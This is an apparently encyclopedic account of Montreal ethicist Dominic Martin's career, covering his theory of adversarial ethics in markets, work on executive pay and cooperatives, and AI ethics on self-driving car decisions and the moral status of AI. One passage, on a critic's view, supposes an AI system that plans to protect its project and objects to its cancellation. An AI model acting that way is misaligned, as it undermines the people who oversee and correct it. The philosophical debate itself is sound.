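# Dominic Martin, professor of ethics at UQAM: career, research and public work

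## Philosophy training and the doctorate on market competition, to 2012

Dominic Martin is a Montreal philosopher who teaches ethics at the management school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He works on business ethics, political philosophy and, since 2016, the ethics of artificial intelligence. Much of his early writing is about what people may do to one another when they compete.

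UQAM is a public French-language university. Its management school, the École des sciences de la gestion (ESG), is its largest faculty, with 281 professors and more than 40 research units, according to UQAM's 2025 job notice *Poste de professeure, professeur en organisation du travail*. Martin works in the school's department of organization and human resources, according to the Council of Canadian Academies' 2022 profile *Dominic Martin*. He also belongs to the Centre de recherche en éthique (CRÉ), an ethics research centre based at the Université de Montréal, where he earned his doctorate.

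### Education

Martin lists only his doctorate on his website, so it is unclear where he studied before it. The oldest publication listed there is "Two Competing Visions of Culture and Identity in Cyberspace", published in the *International Journal of Technology, Knowledge and Society* in 2006. Its title suggests an interest in digital technology ten years before he began to write about AI. His list of events includes a 2009 conference on media ethics at the Université de Montréal. In October 2011 he wrote about the Occupy Wall Street protests for the Montreal daily *La Presse*.

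Martin did his doctorate in philosophy jointly at the Université de Montréal and the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. His thesis, *Rivalité et marchés*, is dated January 2012 and has a subtitle that translates as "an adversarial ethics for economic agents". Two political philosophers, Daniel Weinstock and Axel Gosseries, supervised it. The external examiner was Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher of business and economics. Martin thanks Heath for ideas that strongly influenced the project, and criticizes Heath's own theory in the last chapter. Martin had an office at the Montreal ethics centre for several years, and he also thanks his colleagues at Louvain's Hoover Chair in economic and social ethics.

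### Why rivalry needs an ethics of its own

Martin starts from the harm that people do one another in markets. A firm that grows takes market share from its competitors and may bankrupt them. It presents its products in the best light, which misleads some customers. Customers also bargain and bluff, and firms press their suppliers to cut prices. To decide how much of this is acceptable, Martin prefers to begin from judgements that people already share about other contests, such as hockey games, trials and elections. He declines to deduce rules for business from a complete moral theory, such as utilitarianism, or a theory of justice, such as that of John Rawls, because the more precise the theory, the fewer people outside it will accept those rules, and the officials who regulate markets rarely hold such a precise theory.

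In those contests people change their expectations of one another. Nobody expects an Olympic downhill skier to ski as he would on a family weekend. A lawyer may keep from the court what a client has told her in confidence, although elsewhere such silence might count as deceit. Martin draws two intuitions from such cases. The first is that rivalry is an evil, because it leads people to deceive, hurt and thwart each other. The second is that such conduct can still be acceptable when its benefits outweigh the harm. Philosophers of sport and of law had studied the contests in their own fields. The American philosopher Arthur Applbaum was among the few to treat the subject across fields, mainly as a critic. Martin wanted a general account that could also explain when rivalry is permissible. He calls the field "adversarial ethics", the study of what people may and may not do to one another in such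 settings.

In this account, people are rivals when they share an "exclusive preference", meaning one that cannot be satisfied for all of them. If a cafeteria makes ten sandwiches and ten people each want one, there is no rivalry, but if an eleventh person wants one, all eleven become rivals. Adversarial behaviour is the attempt to satisfy an exclusive preference, which a person can only do at someone else's expense. An adversarial scheme is a pattern of social interaction that relies on rivalry to achieve its purpose. A race is an adversarial scheme because it would have no point if the runners did not try to beat each other. A doctoral seminar is not, even if the students compete for the professor's attention, because it could train them just as well without that competition.

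Martin considers four justifications for allowing adversarial behaviour and settles on the benefits it produces. The claim that rivalry is inevitable is not enough, since one could still suppress as much of it as possible and lose those benefits. Consent works for poker, whose players accept the risk of being bluffed, but not for the many people who never agreed to take part in a market or a lawsuit. Individual liberty explains why two passengers may both try for the last seat on a bus, but this justification no longer applies once one of them harms the other.

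### The test of desirability

Benefits alone are too loose a standard, and Martin develops a stricter one with a story about castaways who need coconuts and palm leaves from an island across a dangerous strait. They can send strong swimmers to fetch supplies for everybody, pay each swimmer one coconut a day, or let each swimmer keep a tenth of what they bring back. None of these is adversarial, since every swimmer can have the reward. The scheme becomes adversarial if only the best swimmers share a tenth of what everyone brings back, because some swimmers must then lose.

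The change can help the whole group. A prize of 5% of the total haul takes half as much from the castaways as giving every swimmer 10% of his or her own, and a single winner still gets more, provided that he or she brought in less than half of the total. Swimmers must also keep up with the best of the others, so the standard rises without anyone setting it. In some schemes the contest also has useful effects that no contestant intends. Opposing lawyers bring out evidence on both sides of a case, and competing traders generate prices from which everyone can tell how scarce a good is.

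Martin thinks the drawbacks of competition are just as systematic. Somebody loses even when everyone behaves well. A swimmer who finds an easy current has a reason to keep it secret, though the group would gain from knowing. People who grow used to tough conduct may come to tolerate worse, until one swimmer lets another drown to save time. What participants pursue also differs from what the institution is for, and the less scrupulous can exploit the difference. Good design reduces these tendencies but cannot remove them.

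Whether to use an adversarial scheme therefore depends on a test in two parts. The balance between the scheme's function and its harms must be acceptable, and it must be better than the balance that other schemes could achieve. For the balance to be acceptable, Martin requires that

- the scheme does its job well enough,
- it causes no more harm than the job needs, and
- the harm that remains is small enough to bear.

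Some harms rule out a scheme no matter what it achieves. The castaways could refuse to humiliate the slowest swimmers in public even if doing so brought in more coconuts. They could also prefer a friendly arrangement with fewer coconuts to a quarrelsome one with more.

Martin counts all harms but only those benefits that belong to the scheme's function, so it is irrelevant that the swimmers get better at water polo. He finds the same asymmetry in just war theory, where an economic boom cannot help to justify an invasion but an economic slump can count against it. He offers no formula for weighing harms against benefits. Those who design an institution have to estimate its effects, try it, and revise or drop it if the results are disappointing.

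The most serious objection to this approach comes from Applbaum's 1999 book. If enough benefit can justify harm, it can in principle justify any harm, and the person harmed may have no reason to accept it. Applbaum would ask instead whether everyone who bears the burden could reasonably consent. He adds that defenders of adversarial institutions exaggerate their benefits. One of his examples is the airline executive Howard Putnam, who hid the state of his company's finances in the days before it went bankrupt so that customers and creditors would not abandon it. It is open to question whether the economy produces more because people tolerate such concealment.

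Martin replies that both halves of the objection are incomplete. The demand for reasonable consent follows from a Kantian contractualism, and Applbaum expressly declines to argue that it is better than other moral theories. Applbaum also leaves open whether the benefits are exaggerated in the cases he discusses. This reply is effective against Applbaum's argument as it stands, but it does not show that a ruined competitor has been given a reason to accept ruin. Martin's test can cover that complaint under harms too grave to bear, but the people who apply the test must decide which harms those are, and he accepts that they may reach different verdicts on the same scheme.

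### Why he holds that the market passes

Applying the test requires first saying what a market is for. Martin argues from the view that economic institutions have a productive function. They should allocate resources to satisfy more of people's preferences, and other institutions can redistribute the proceeds. He chooses this modest aim because utilitarians, followers of Rawls and some Marxists can all accept it, though he admits that libertarians may not, since they put freedom of exchange before output. He considers one alternative to the market, an economy in which a central authority directs exchanges.

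His main evidence is a mathematical result that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient state, in which nobody's preferences can be better satisfied without somebody else's being less satisfied. They also proved that a society can reach any such state through the market if it changes what people own at the start. This starting point matters because a Pareto-efficient state can still include great poverty.

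The conditions include full information for all parties, costless transactions, and no buyer or seller large enough to influence prices. No real market meets them all, and Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that once one condition fails, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Martin concedes the difficulty but replies that nobody has shown, by mathematics or by experience, that an administered economy is efficient. This argument puts the burden of proof on defenders of planning, but it is much weaker than a proof that real markets are efficient. Martin treats his conclusion as provisional, writing that if a computer could calculate a better allocation, society ought to use it.

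Martin's verdict also covers only ordinary goods traded within one country. He leaves out international markets, health care, education, weapons, human organs and several other goods because the harms there may be different. He also doubts that competition should ever be as fierce as possible, and gives the example of a drug industry with no rules for measuring whether its products are safe and effective.

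### The limits of the permission

If a market passes the test, the people in it must be free to compete, but this permission does not cover all their dealings. A hockey player may check an opponent into the boards, but not a teammate or the referee. Martin divides the duties of an economic agent in the same way, and credits the idea to the philosopher Wayne Norman. The argument from efficiency permits adversarial conduct towards others in the market. It does not permit such conduct inside the firm or towards outsiders such as governments, because it concerns only market exchanges. Martin expects a more cooperative morality to apply in both cases, but does not work it out because that would require a theory of what a firm is and another of its political role. He later published the threefold division as a journal article.

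Competing within the market also has limits, which Martin sums up in the English abstract of *Rivalité et marchés* as an "ideal of beneficial rivalry" with three principles. Competitors should keep their adversarial conduct within the scheme, respect its rules, and act in ways that allow the scheme to keep passing the test. The last principle applies when the rules are vague or missing, and competitors must then consider whether the scheme would still be desirable if their conduct became widespread.

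A mobile phone company might cut its prices and improve its coverage until a competitor loses its customers and closes. The test applies to the market in which this happens. Companies serve customers well partly because customers can leave, so such losses are part of how the market works. Regulators should still look for rules, such as rules on honest advertising, that would reduce the harm without weakening the incentive to serve customers well. They must also judge whether the remaining losses, to workers and owners among others, are bearable, and the answer may vary by country. The last step is to compare the result with what a ministry running phone service could do. On Martin's view of ordinary markets, the ministry would do worse, and the winning company did nothing wrong by winning.

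How the company won is a separate question. A manager fails to keep the rivalry between competitors if she withholds information from her own colleagues as she would from a competitor, or if she misleads the regulator. The company must obey competition law, criminal law and the traffic code. It may not agree with a competitor to compete less hard, because a market full of such agreements would stop adjusting supply to what people want. Martin thinks it would be admirable for the company to treat rivals as it would like to be treated, but he does not require this, because the market could not function if it were compulsory. He supports antitrust law because every company has a reason to want its competitors gone, but the market would lose much of its value if one company got its wish.

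### Other theories of business ethics

When Martin wrote, two theories dominated the debate about what firms owe to whom. Shareholder primacy, popularised by the economist Milton Friedman, is the view that managers should run a firm for the gain of its owners, within the law and ethical custom. In stakeholder theory, associated with the philosopher Edward Freeman, a firm has obligations to everyone with a stake in it, such as employees, suppliers and customers. Martin sees both theories as responses to a dilemma. Markets are efficient, but they work by letting people harm each other. In his reading, Friedman's view favours the efficiency and Freeman's aims to limit the harm. Martin proposes to give up the search for a single rule. A firm may be hard on a competitor, but this does not entitle it to treat its staff as harshly, and its duties to its staff do not oblige it to spare the competitor.

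He is also wary of settling the matter by law. Critics of stakeholder theory often say that a firm is the private property of its shareholders, so running it for anyone else would violate their rights. Martin thinks this argument assumes that the law is right to give shareholders those rights, when that is what needs defending. He holds that good law should follow from morality, but that firms should obey a bad law while they try to change it.

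Martin's views are closest to those of Heath and the American business ethicist Lynn Sharp Paine. All three justify the market in similar terms, permit adversarial conduct in it and set limits on that conduct. Martin objects that Paine does not say precisely which limits in her ideal of positive competition are obligatory and which are merely admirable. He also thinks she confines rivalry too much to competing firms, since buyers and sellers are also rivals, each wanting a better deal.

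Martin disagrees more fundamentally with Heath's ideal of healthy competition, under which firms must not exploit market failures. These are situations where competition does not lead to an efficient result, as when the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer cannot see. Martin answers that such failures are hard to identify in a real economy, that it is hard to say who caused them, and that firms must sometimes take advantage of them for the market to work at all. His own principles raise some of the same difficulties. One of the three requires a manager to judge a doubtful practice by predicting what the market would be like if everyone adopted it, and Martin calls this principle the most complex to apply.

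## From Toronto to UQAM: business ethics since 2012

Martin's first known post after the doctorate was at the University of Toronto, where Joseph Heath also taught. The university's Centre for Ethics listed him as a postdoctoral fellow in its notice for his talk on 13 February 2013. Martin gives the talk's title as "The Desirability of Rivalry, A Two-Step Test", which suggests he was presenting the test from his thesis. A month later he spoke at the Ted Rogers School of Management, also in Toronto, on why a poker code of ethics is harder to honour than people think. He gives no dates for the fellowship and mentions no other post before UQAM.

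It is unclear when he joined UQAM, because neither his website nor his profiles with research organizations give a starting date. He organized a workshop with one of UQAM's research chairs in June 2017, but he may have worked elsewhere at the time. His rank is also unclear. The Council of Canadian Academies called him a professor in May 2022, and an undated profile by Obvia, a Quebec research network on the effects of AI and digital technology, does the same. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as an assistant professor on a page that includes a journal issue from 2026. Both descriptions may be correct, because Canadian universities use "professor" for every rank from assistant to full, or the rank on PhilPeople may be out of date.

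Martin says his teaching and research cover business ethics, ethics and economics, and political philosophy, but he names no courses. Apart from AI, his main interests are what people owe one another in adversarial institutions, how justice requires firms to be owned and governed, and economic inequality.

### From the thesis to the journals

The first article to come out of the thesis was Martin's *The Contained-Rivalry Requirement and a 'Triple Feature' Program for Business Ethics* (2013). He had presented a version of it to the Society for Business Ethics in 2010, before he finished the doctorate. The argument centres on the thesis's division of duties between dealings in the market, inside the firm and with outsiders. The last part sets out the advantages of this division over shareholder primacy and stakeholder theory.

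In the same year Martin published a short critique of Wayne Norman, the philosopher he credits with the idea for the division. Norman had pointed out in 2011 that business ethicists usually defend duties beyond the law with concepts very different from those governments use to justify the law. A government might ban misleading advertisements because markets work badly when buyers lack information. A business ethicist who wants firms to go further than the ban is likely to appeal to stakeholders or corporate citizenship. Norman proposed using the government's kind of reasoning for both, and treating the further duties as a form of self-regulation. He thought this would also help to distinguish real obligations from admirable but optional acts of charity.

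Martin's reply, "The Unification Challenge", questions two parts of this proposal. The first is the name, because people in markets could regulate themselves by many different norms, and these need not come from the justification for markets. A family firm might follow its founder's religious rules, for instance. This is a fair point, but Norman could drop the word "self-regulation" and keep the rest of his proposal.

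The second objection is that a closer match between the two sets of norms might cause problems for liberty in the market. A firm is legally free to do whatever the law does not forbid, but it loses some of that freedom if the reasons behind the law also bind it in cases the law does not cover. Martin's own theory is open to a similar objection. He holds that when rules are vague or missing, competitors should act in ways that keep the market desirable, so he too derives duties beyond the law from the justification for the market.

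He continued to work on these questions at conferences. In 2014 he organized a session of the Society for Business Ethics on whether a unified, or "just 'grounded'", theory is feasible. He also returned several times to his disagreement with Heath. In a 2013 talk he asked when a market fails and when someone in it exploits the failure, the difficulty he had raised against Heath in his thesis. By 2017 he was speaking about the trade-off between efficiency and equality in Heath's work.

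### When institutions should use rivalry

Martin's next article on rivalry is about the design of institutions. It responds to the philosopher Thomas Pogge's 2011 essay on the "Achilles' heel" of competitive systems. Pogge suggested that adversarial schemes have the great advantage of forcing people to show how well they can perform, but the weakness of giving them a reason to manipulate the rules. He thought that people in other incentive schemes can easily play down their performance but are less inclined to manipulate the rules.

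If a company pays each salesperson a bonus for beating a personal target, and bases next year's target on this year's sales, a good salesperson has a reason to sell less than she could. If the company instead gives one bonus to whoever sells the most, she may lose it by holding back, but she now has more to gain from persuading her manager to count doubtful orders.

The title of *There Is No Bathing in River Styx* (2016) plays on Pogge's and refers to the river that, in Greek myth, made Achilles invulnerable except at the heel by which his mother held him. Martin argues that the two weaknesses are not split between adversarial and other schemes as Pogge suggests, because people also play down their performance in adversarial schemes and manipulate rules in the others. A runner who is far ahead, for instance, can slow down without losing, and a salesperson with a personal target may still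 argue about what counts as a sale.

If Martin is right, an institution cannot get rid of rule manipulation simply by giving up competition. But examples alone do not settle the dispute, because Pogge's claim is partly about degree. The answer also depends on how often people manipulate rules under each kind of scheme, which is an empirical question.

Martin does think that adversarial schemes have advantages. They may motivate people more effectively at a lower cost, improve performance automatically, and benefit the whole system in ways that other schemes do not. He had described similar advantages in the thesis, using the example of the castaways and their prize for the best swimmers. According to the article, the advantages depend on designing the scheme properly and using it in the right situation.

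"The Desirability of Institutionalized Rivalry" took much longer to appear. Martin gave a talk under that title at Yale in 2018, five years after the similar one in Toronto. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* published the article in 2022 and included it in a 2026 issue, so PhilPeople lists it twice. According to Martin, writers on adversarial ethics such as Arthur Applbaum, the legal philosopher David Luban and Heath try to establish how people should behave in a trial, an election or a market, but do not examine whether institutions that work through rivalry are desirable, given their benefits and drawbacks. Applbaum does raise doubts about the benefits, so this criticism may seem unfair to him, but he does not resolve those doubts, which leaves room for a general test.

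In the article, Martin clarifies what institutionalized rivalry is, then compares the advantages and problems that adversarial schemes share. He uses this comparison to outline minimal requirements for calling a scheme desirable.

The article differs from the thesis mainly in scope. The thesis used the test in an argument about the market, while the article applies it to adversarial schemes in general. Its references include works on duels, doping in sport, negative election campaigns and proportionality in war, as well as a study of French criminal justice, which relies less on a contest between lawyers. The test compares rivalry with the alternatives, and a working court system that is less adversarial gives a firmer basis for comparison than the centrally administered economy that Martin had set against the market.

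### Executive pay and inequality

Martin wrote his main article on pay with Michel Magnan, who held a chair in accounting at Concordia University in Montreal, according to IGOPP's *remuneration des dirigeants* (2014). IGOPP is a Montreal institute that studies the governance of private and public organizations. Magnan was on the working group that the institute set up in September 2011 to make recommendations on executive pay. According to IGOPP's *Executive compensation*, the resulting policy paper found that the pay of Canadian chief executives had caught up with that of Americans and called for fundamental changes in pay practices.

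Much of the public argument about executives is over how much they earn. Magnan and Martin (2019), in *Executive Compensation and Employee Remuneration*, look instead at the principles that people use to justify pay, and ask whether the same ones apply to executives and to lower-ranking employees. They examine three areas:

- benchmarking, in which a firm sets pay by comparing it with what others pay,
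- employees' engagement, fidelity and loyalty, and
- "both-ends-dipping", their term for receiving benefits both before and after the fact for the same work.

A firm might, for example, compare its chief executive with the heads of much larger companies, but its clerks only with other clerks in the same town. It might pay an executive extra to stay while treating loyalty as a clerk's duty. Both-ends-dipping would occur if an executive received one bonus for agreeing to turn a division around and another for doing it.

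Magnan and Martin observe that firms justify the pay of executives and employees by different or incoherent principles, or apply the same principles differently. They also observe that these inconsistencies tend to benefit executives, harm employees, or both. They end the article by asking whether there is any reason to think about executive pay differently. They suspect that the principles may serve ends other than fairness.

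An argument from consistency does not require a complete theory of fair pay. People who think pay should follow the market and people who think it should follow effort can both object when a firm changes its principle depending on who benefits. A defender of executive pay could answer that an executive's decisions affect the whole company, so keeping a good one is worth more. That might justify a larger payment under the same principle, but it would not explain why executives' loyalty deserves a reward and employees' loyalty does not. The argument does not settle how a firm should remove the inconsistency, which it could do by paying executives less or by treating employees more generously.

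Martin had already written about inequality in 2015, in a review essay on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argues that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital exceeds economic growth, and he recommends a global tax on capital. According to PhilPeople, the essay makes two criticisms of Piketty's analysis and devotes more space to his solutions. Martin thinks Piketty pays too little attention to human capital, meaning people's skills and education, and neglects absolute levels of income and capital per person. Absolute levels matter because the gap between rich and poor can widen while both become better off. Martin later reviewed a book by the British economist Anthony Atkinson on what can be done about inequality.

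### Cooperatives and the ownership of firms

Martin largely left duties inside the firm out of his thesis. He came closer to this subject through his work on cooperatives, businesses owned by their customers, workers or suppliers. In 2022 he was an associate researcher at UQAM's research chair on cooperatives, the Chaire de coopération Guy-Bernier.

Martin lists several events on the subject. The 2017 workshop was on ethics and financial cooperatives. In 2018 he helped organize a symposium on the cooperative as a political institution at the annual congress of the Canadian Philosophical Association. That year he also helped the chair organize an international conference on markets, justice and cooperatives. A panel followed in Sherbrooke in 2019.

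Much of this work concerns the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who tried to explain why investors, rather than workers, customers or suppliers, own most large firms. He argued that ownership tends to go to the group whose ownership keeps total costs lowest, including the owners' costs of governing the firm and everyone else's costs of dealing with it by contract. Investors often have an advantage because they mostly want the same thing, a good return. Workers may disagree about wages, hours and whose jobs to protect, which makes it more costly for them to govern together.

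Martin appears to doubt that efficiency is the whole explanation. His talk at the 2017 workshop was about the "resistance" of less efficient investor ownership, and an unfinished paper on Hansmann has "path dependency" in its title. Path dependency means that earlier choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. If banks, lawyers and business schools are used to investor-owned firms, a cooperative may struggle even where it would be more efficient. Martin's publication list, which runs to 2021, includes no article on cooperatives, so his position is known mainly from the titles of talks.

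### Moral competence

Martin's theory of rivalry relies on managers' judgement where the rules are unclear. In 2023 he and his co-authors published a critical review in the journal *Ethics & Behavior* of research on moral competence. The review identifies the most common conceptions of moral competence and the ways researchers measure it.

Moral judgement is the most common element of moral competence in the literature, but there are many others. There are also many measures, including standardized tests. The review's title calls moral competence a "thin concept". The variety of elements and measures is a practical problem for anyone using the research, for example to choose a training course for managers. Two tests of moral competence may measure different abilities, in which case their scores are not comparable.

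### Public commentary

On 31 July 2013, Martin discussed corporate responsibility for the Lac-Mégantic disaster on the public broadcaster Radio-Canada. Earlier that month, a runaway train carrying crude oil had derailed and exploded in the Quebec town, killing 47 people. The case falls under the least developed part of his theory at the time. Most of the victims were neither customers nor competitors of the railway, so the permission to compete hard could not excuse the harm to them.

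In 2017 he spoke on Radio-Canada about why society accepts tax avoidance. *Éthique*, an undated item in the Quebec health professionals' publication Profession Santé, presents an interview with him about pay gaps in the health care system.

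## First work on AI: machine decisions and moral status, 2016 to 2021

After his doctorate, Martin's main subject in technology was bitcoin, on which he gave a talk in 2014 and wrote a magazine article in 2015. He began to write about AI in the spring of 2016, when he tried out the ideas for his first academic paper on the subject at the Centre de recherche en éthique. In May he and J.-P. Arcoragi published *Preparing for a future with artificial intelligence* (2016) in *Policy Options*, the magazine of a Montreal think tank.

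AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Martin and Arcoragi saw this and the arrival of AI in commercial products as signs of fundamental and irreversible social change. They also reported a growing conviction in the field that "strong AI", meaning systems at least as intelligent as people, was more than a distant possibility. They were troubled by how little anyone was doing to prepare, and called for better public information, more research in the humanities and social sciences, preparation for job losses, and work on safety. They praised the Future of Life Institute as a model for the research, but confused it with the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford.

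Martin's clearest statement on extreme risks from AI is the passage on safety. He and Arcoragi describe the fear that very intelligent systems may escape human control, and they list dangers that range from faulty drones to human extinction. They do not say how likely any of these is, and they find it hard to assess a technology that does not exist yet and may have resources far superior to our own. They conclude that the threat should neither cloud people's judgement nor be overlooked. In the meantime, they think governments should at least be able to monitor and regulate AI, perhaps through new agencies. They mention a proposal by Dries Buytaert, creator of the web publishing software Drupal, for an American agency that would oversee data and algorithms as the Food and Drug Administration oversees food and drugs. Martin does not seem to have published a fuller view on superintelligence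 or loss of control since, though his next paper cites Bostrom's work on superintelligence and existential risk.

In 2017 Martin contributed a chapter, "Frankenstein, Incorporé, 2.0", to *Sauvons la justice*, a book co-edited by Daniel Weinstock, one of his thesis supervisors. The chapter's title echoes *Frankenstein, Incorporated*, a 1931 book by the American legal scholar Maurice Wormser about the power of corporations. It suggests a comparison between companies and AI, both of which people create and may fail to control.

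### Talks on algorithmic accountability

Between 2017 and 2019 Martin gave talks on algorithmic accountability, the duty of those who build or use an algorithm to account for its decisions. He spoke at a workshop on AI and humanity in New York, to information technology professionals in Quebec City, and at academic meetings in Montreal, Gatineau and Toronto.

Several of the titles contain the phrase "search ranking to neural networking", and the results of these two technologies are not equally easy to explain. A company that ranks web pages by rules its engineers wrote can say which rules moved a page down the list, even if it prefers to keep them secret. A neural network adjusts a very large number of internal values during training, and even its designers may be unable to tell from those values why it produced a result. A bank that uses such a network to refuse a loan might therefore be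 unable to explain the refusal, even if it wanted to.

Martin's 2017 paper mentions two cases that show why people want such explanations. Software for predicting whether offenders would reoffend was twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as high-risk, and a study of Google's advertising found that women were less likely than men to see ads for highly paid jobs. The title of one of his 2019 talks refers to the obligation to give an account "and its limits", so he apparently does not think the duty is absolute. He still lists the paper on the subject as work in progress, and it is unclear where he would set those limits.

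### Who should decide what a machine does

"Who Should Decide How Machines Make Morally Laden Decisions?", which Martin published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2017, is about who should settle such decisions in advance, rather than who is accountable for them afterwards. He defines an autonomous machine as one that performs a task without human intervention in real time. He does not try to draw an exact boundary around morally laden decisions, but regards some cases as straightforward, such as those in which someone may die or suffer physical or mental harm. Engineers can design a self-driving car to recognize many of these cases.

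*Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?*, published in The Conversation, presents the well-known tunnel problem. A self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in the road. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Philosophers disagree about which is right, but someone still has to decide how to program the car. Martin considers four candidates for making that choice and, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, finds shortcomings in all of them.

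If nobody intervenes, the manufacturer decides whom a self-driving car protects in a crash, because it writes the software. The market gives no say to a child in the road, although drivers who dislike one company's choice can buy from another. *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated research article from Science in the Classroom, includes the warning that cars programmed to sacrifice their passengers might put buyers off. Martin cites the survey results, which showed that most people thought self-driving cars should minimize total deaths, even at the passengers' expense, but that most also said they would not buy such a car. A manufacturer that follows demand would therefore protect the passengers, contrary to what the same customers think is right.

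A 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine compares the passenger to a patient. Doctors inform patients and let them choose because the patients' own lives are at stake, and on this view a carmaker should likewise explain the options and let the owner choose the setting. Martin repeats a joke that cars could have a dial running from "deontological" to "consequentialist", like the balance control on a car radio. A consequentialist would save as many lives as possible, while a deontologist would give more weight to the wrong of killing someone to do so. Martin adds that real settings need not be so crude.

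The comparison with medicine is weak in one respect, because a patient who refuses surgery does not usually endanger a stranger, whereas the owner's setting also determines what happens to the child. Martin is also interested in how circumstances affect human choices, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on fast and slow thinking. A passenger at the mouth of the tunnel has no time to deliberate, while an owner who chooses in advance does but may click through the question on the day he collects the car.

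Society could decide collectively, through a legislature or regulator that sets one rule for all cars, which would give pedestrians a say. Martin thinks this may be an advantage of self-driving cars over human drivers, because it may be easier to decide collectively how the cars behave. A law cannot ensure that a frightened human driver follows it in half a second.

Finding out what the public wants is harder. Others had suggested focus groups and opinion polls, but Martin asks whom to survey, how to allow for differences of age, gender and culture, and what to do if no clear trend emerges. Another problem is that the same people can give one answer as citizens and another as buyers, as they did in the survey on self-driving cars.

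Collective rules also limit freedom. Martin considers an argument by the philosopher Ian Carter that governments should interfere as little as possible while a technology is developing, because they cannot always foresee its drawbacks. Carter makes an exception for technologies with obvious dangers. Cars seem to fall under this exception, and Martin recalls that American car lobbyists objected every time the authorities tried to raise safety standards.

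**Another machine.** Engineers could build a separate system that makes moral decisions, or that infers people's values from their behaviour, and have the car follow it. But somebody must then decide how the second machine decides. Martin makes a related point about the proposal that machines should teach themselves. If the makers shape how a machine learns, they are in effect the ones deciding, and if it learns from its users, the users have the main influence. This option would be distinct only if the machine learned with a high degree of autonomy.

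Martin concludes that different approaches suit different machines, situations and decisions. For a car, this could mean setting a collective rule for the tunnel, where a stranger's life is at stake, but letting the owner choose between a fast route and a scenic one. The conclusion is sensible, but it gives considerable power to whoever sorts decisions into these categories, and people could disagree about how to sort them. For example, cyclists might disagree with an insurer who calls the distance a car keeps from them a technical matter.

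He returned to the subject in *Agents moraux artificiels* (2023), a talk on whether and how people can create an artificial moral agent. To avoid too much speculation, he distinguishes agents with high moral competence from those with low competence, which engineers can already build. He also recommends looking beyond the general approach and considering which "proxies and signals" could best give a machine moral information.

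### The moral status of AI

Martin also worked with Martin Gibert, an AI ethics researcher at the Université de Montréal, on whether people could owe anything to the machine itself. According to La Vie des idées' *Martin Gibert*, Gibert also co-edits a journal against speciesism, the practice of giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. In 2018 the two published an article in *Policy Options* whose French title translates as "Will animal ethics save the robots?" It was the forerunner of a longer paper, *In search of the moral status of AI* (2021), which covers the main arguments for giving AI moral status.

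A being has moral status when it counts morally for its own sake. This differs from moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for one's actions. A baby has moral status but no responsibilities, and Gibert and Martin see no reason why an AI system could not be in the same position. They also warn against testing for moral status by asking whom one would rescue in an emergency. Someone may have good reason to save a painting before a plant, even if only the plant has moral status, and saving a child before an elderly man does not imply that the man has none.

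The argument from indirect duties goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people should not be cruel to animals because it makes them crueller to other people. A child who kicks a robot or insults a voice assistant might become crueller to people in the same way. Gibert and Martin leave this argument aside because it gives no reason to consider the machine for its own sake. The duty would disappear if kicking robots turned out to make people gentler with each other.

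According to the **relational argument**, developed by the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, an entity's moral status depends less on what it is like inside than on how people relate to it. A robot that has kept a widower company for ten years might have moral status for that reason. Gibert and Martin reject this view, partly because of universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement apply to all relevantly similar cases. It would be strange if the widower's robot could be wronged but an identical one that had spent the ten years in a warehouse could not. It would be stranger still if a human being counted for less because nobody cared about them.

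Gibert and Martin also reject the argument from **intelligence**. Some machines may eventually meet any reasonable definition of intelligence, but people do not think that a brilliant person has more moral status than a slow one. They add that egalitarians such as John Rawls object even to letting natural talent determine people's opportunities. If intelligence is a poor reason for giving someone a better position in society, it is hard to see why it should determine who has moral status at all.

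The argument from **life** is more successful. Some ethicists hold that all living things matter, including plants, and a program that maintained and copied itself might be alive in some sense. But most people regard artificial life as a simulation, and even a program that was really alive would have only a weak moral status, perhaps like that of a plant. A related argument is based on **information**. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives some intrinsic worth to everything that exists, considered as an information object, which would include an AI system but also a spreadsheet. The philosopher Philip Brey replied that inanimate things may be valuable because they matter to persons. Gibert and Martin observe that this leads back to indirect duties or to relations.

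That leaves **sentience**, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A sentient being can suffer, so it merits consideration for its own sake. Gibert and Martin combine this with a principle they take from Aristotle, that people should treat like cases alike. If a dog's pain is a reason not to hurt the dog, then the same pain in a machine is a reason not to hurt the machine, whatever the machine is made of. The argument is strong because it asks people only to apply consistently what most of them already believe about animals. It applies only to sentient machines, however, and Gibert and Martin stated in 2021 that no AI system was sentient at the current level of technology. On their view, a person who lied to Apple's assistant Siri did not wrong Siri.

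The argument alone does not provide a way to recognize sentience in a machine. Animals at least share a nervous system and an evolutionary history with humans. A chatbot can describe pain because it has learned from people's descriptions, whether or not it feels any. Judging by behaviour alone would avoid having to look inside the machine, but people would then have to treat a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that acts like a person but feels nothing, as a person.

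### Criticism and replies

In *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?*, Ladak (2023) accepts most of the argument but makes an important criticism. Ladak agrees that all sentient AI should qualify, but thinks there is also a strong case for including some AI systems that have preferences and goals but no feelings. The problem hardly arises with animals, because sophisticated goals and feelings tend to go together in them, but they might not in a machine. An AI system could spend years on a project, make plans to protect it and object when someone cancelled it, without minding in the way a person would.

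A defender of sentience can ask why the cancellation would be bad for a system that feels nothing. A chess program has the goal of winning, and nobody wrongs it by switching it off. Ladak therefore has to explain why complex goals matter when simple ones do not. Still, the criticism exposes a gap in Gibert and Martin's argument, because showing that sentience is enough for moral status does not show that it is necessary. Their case against the alternatives depends on how complete their list of alternatives is. They mention a proposal by the philosopher Erica Neely to include every being that has interests, but only in a note.

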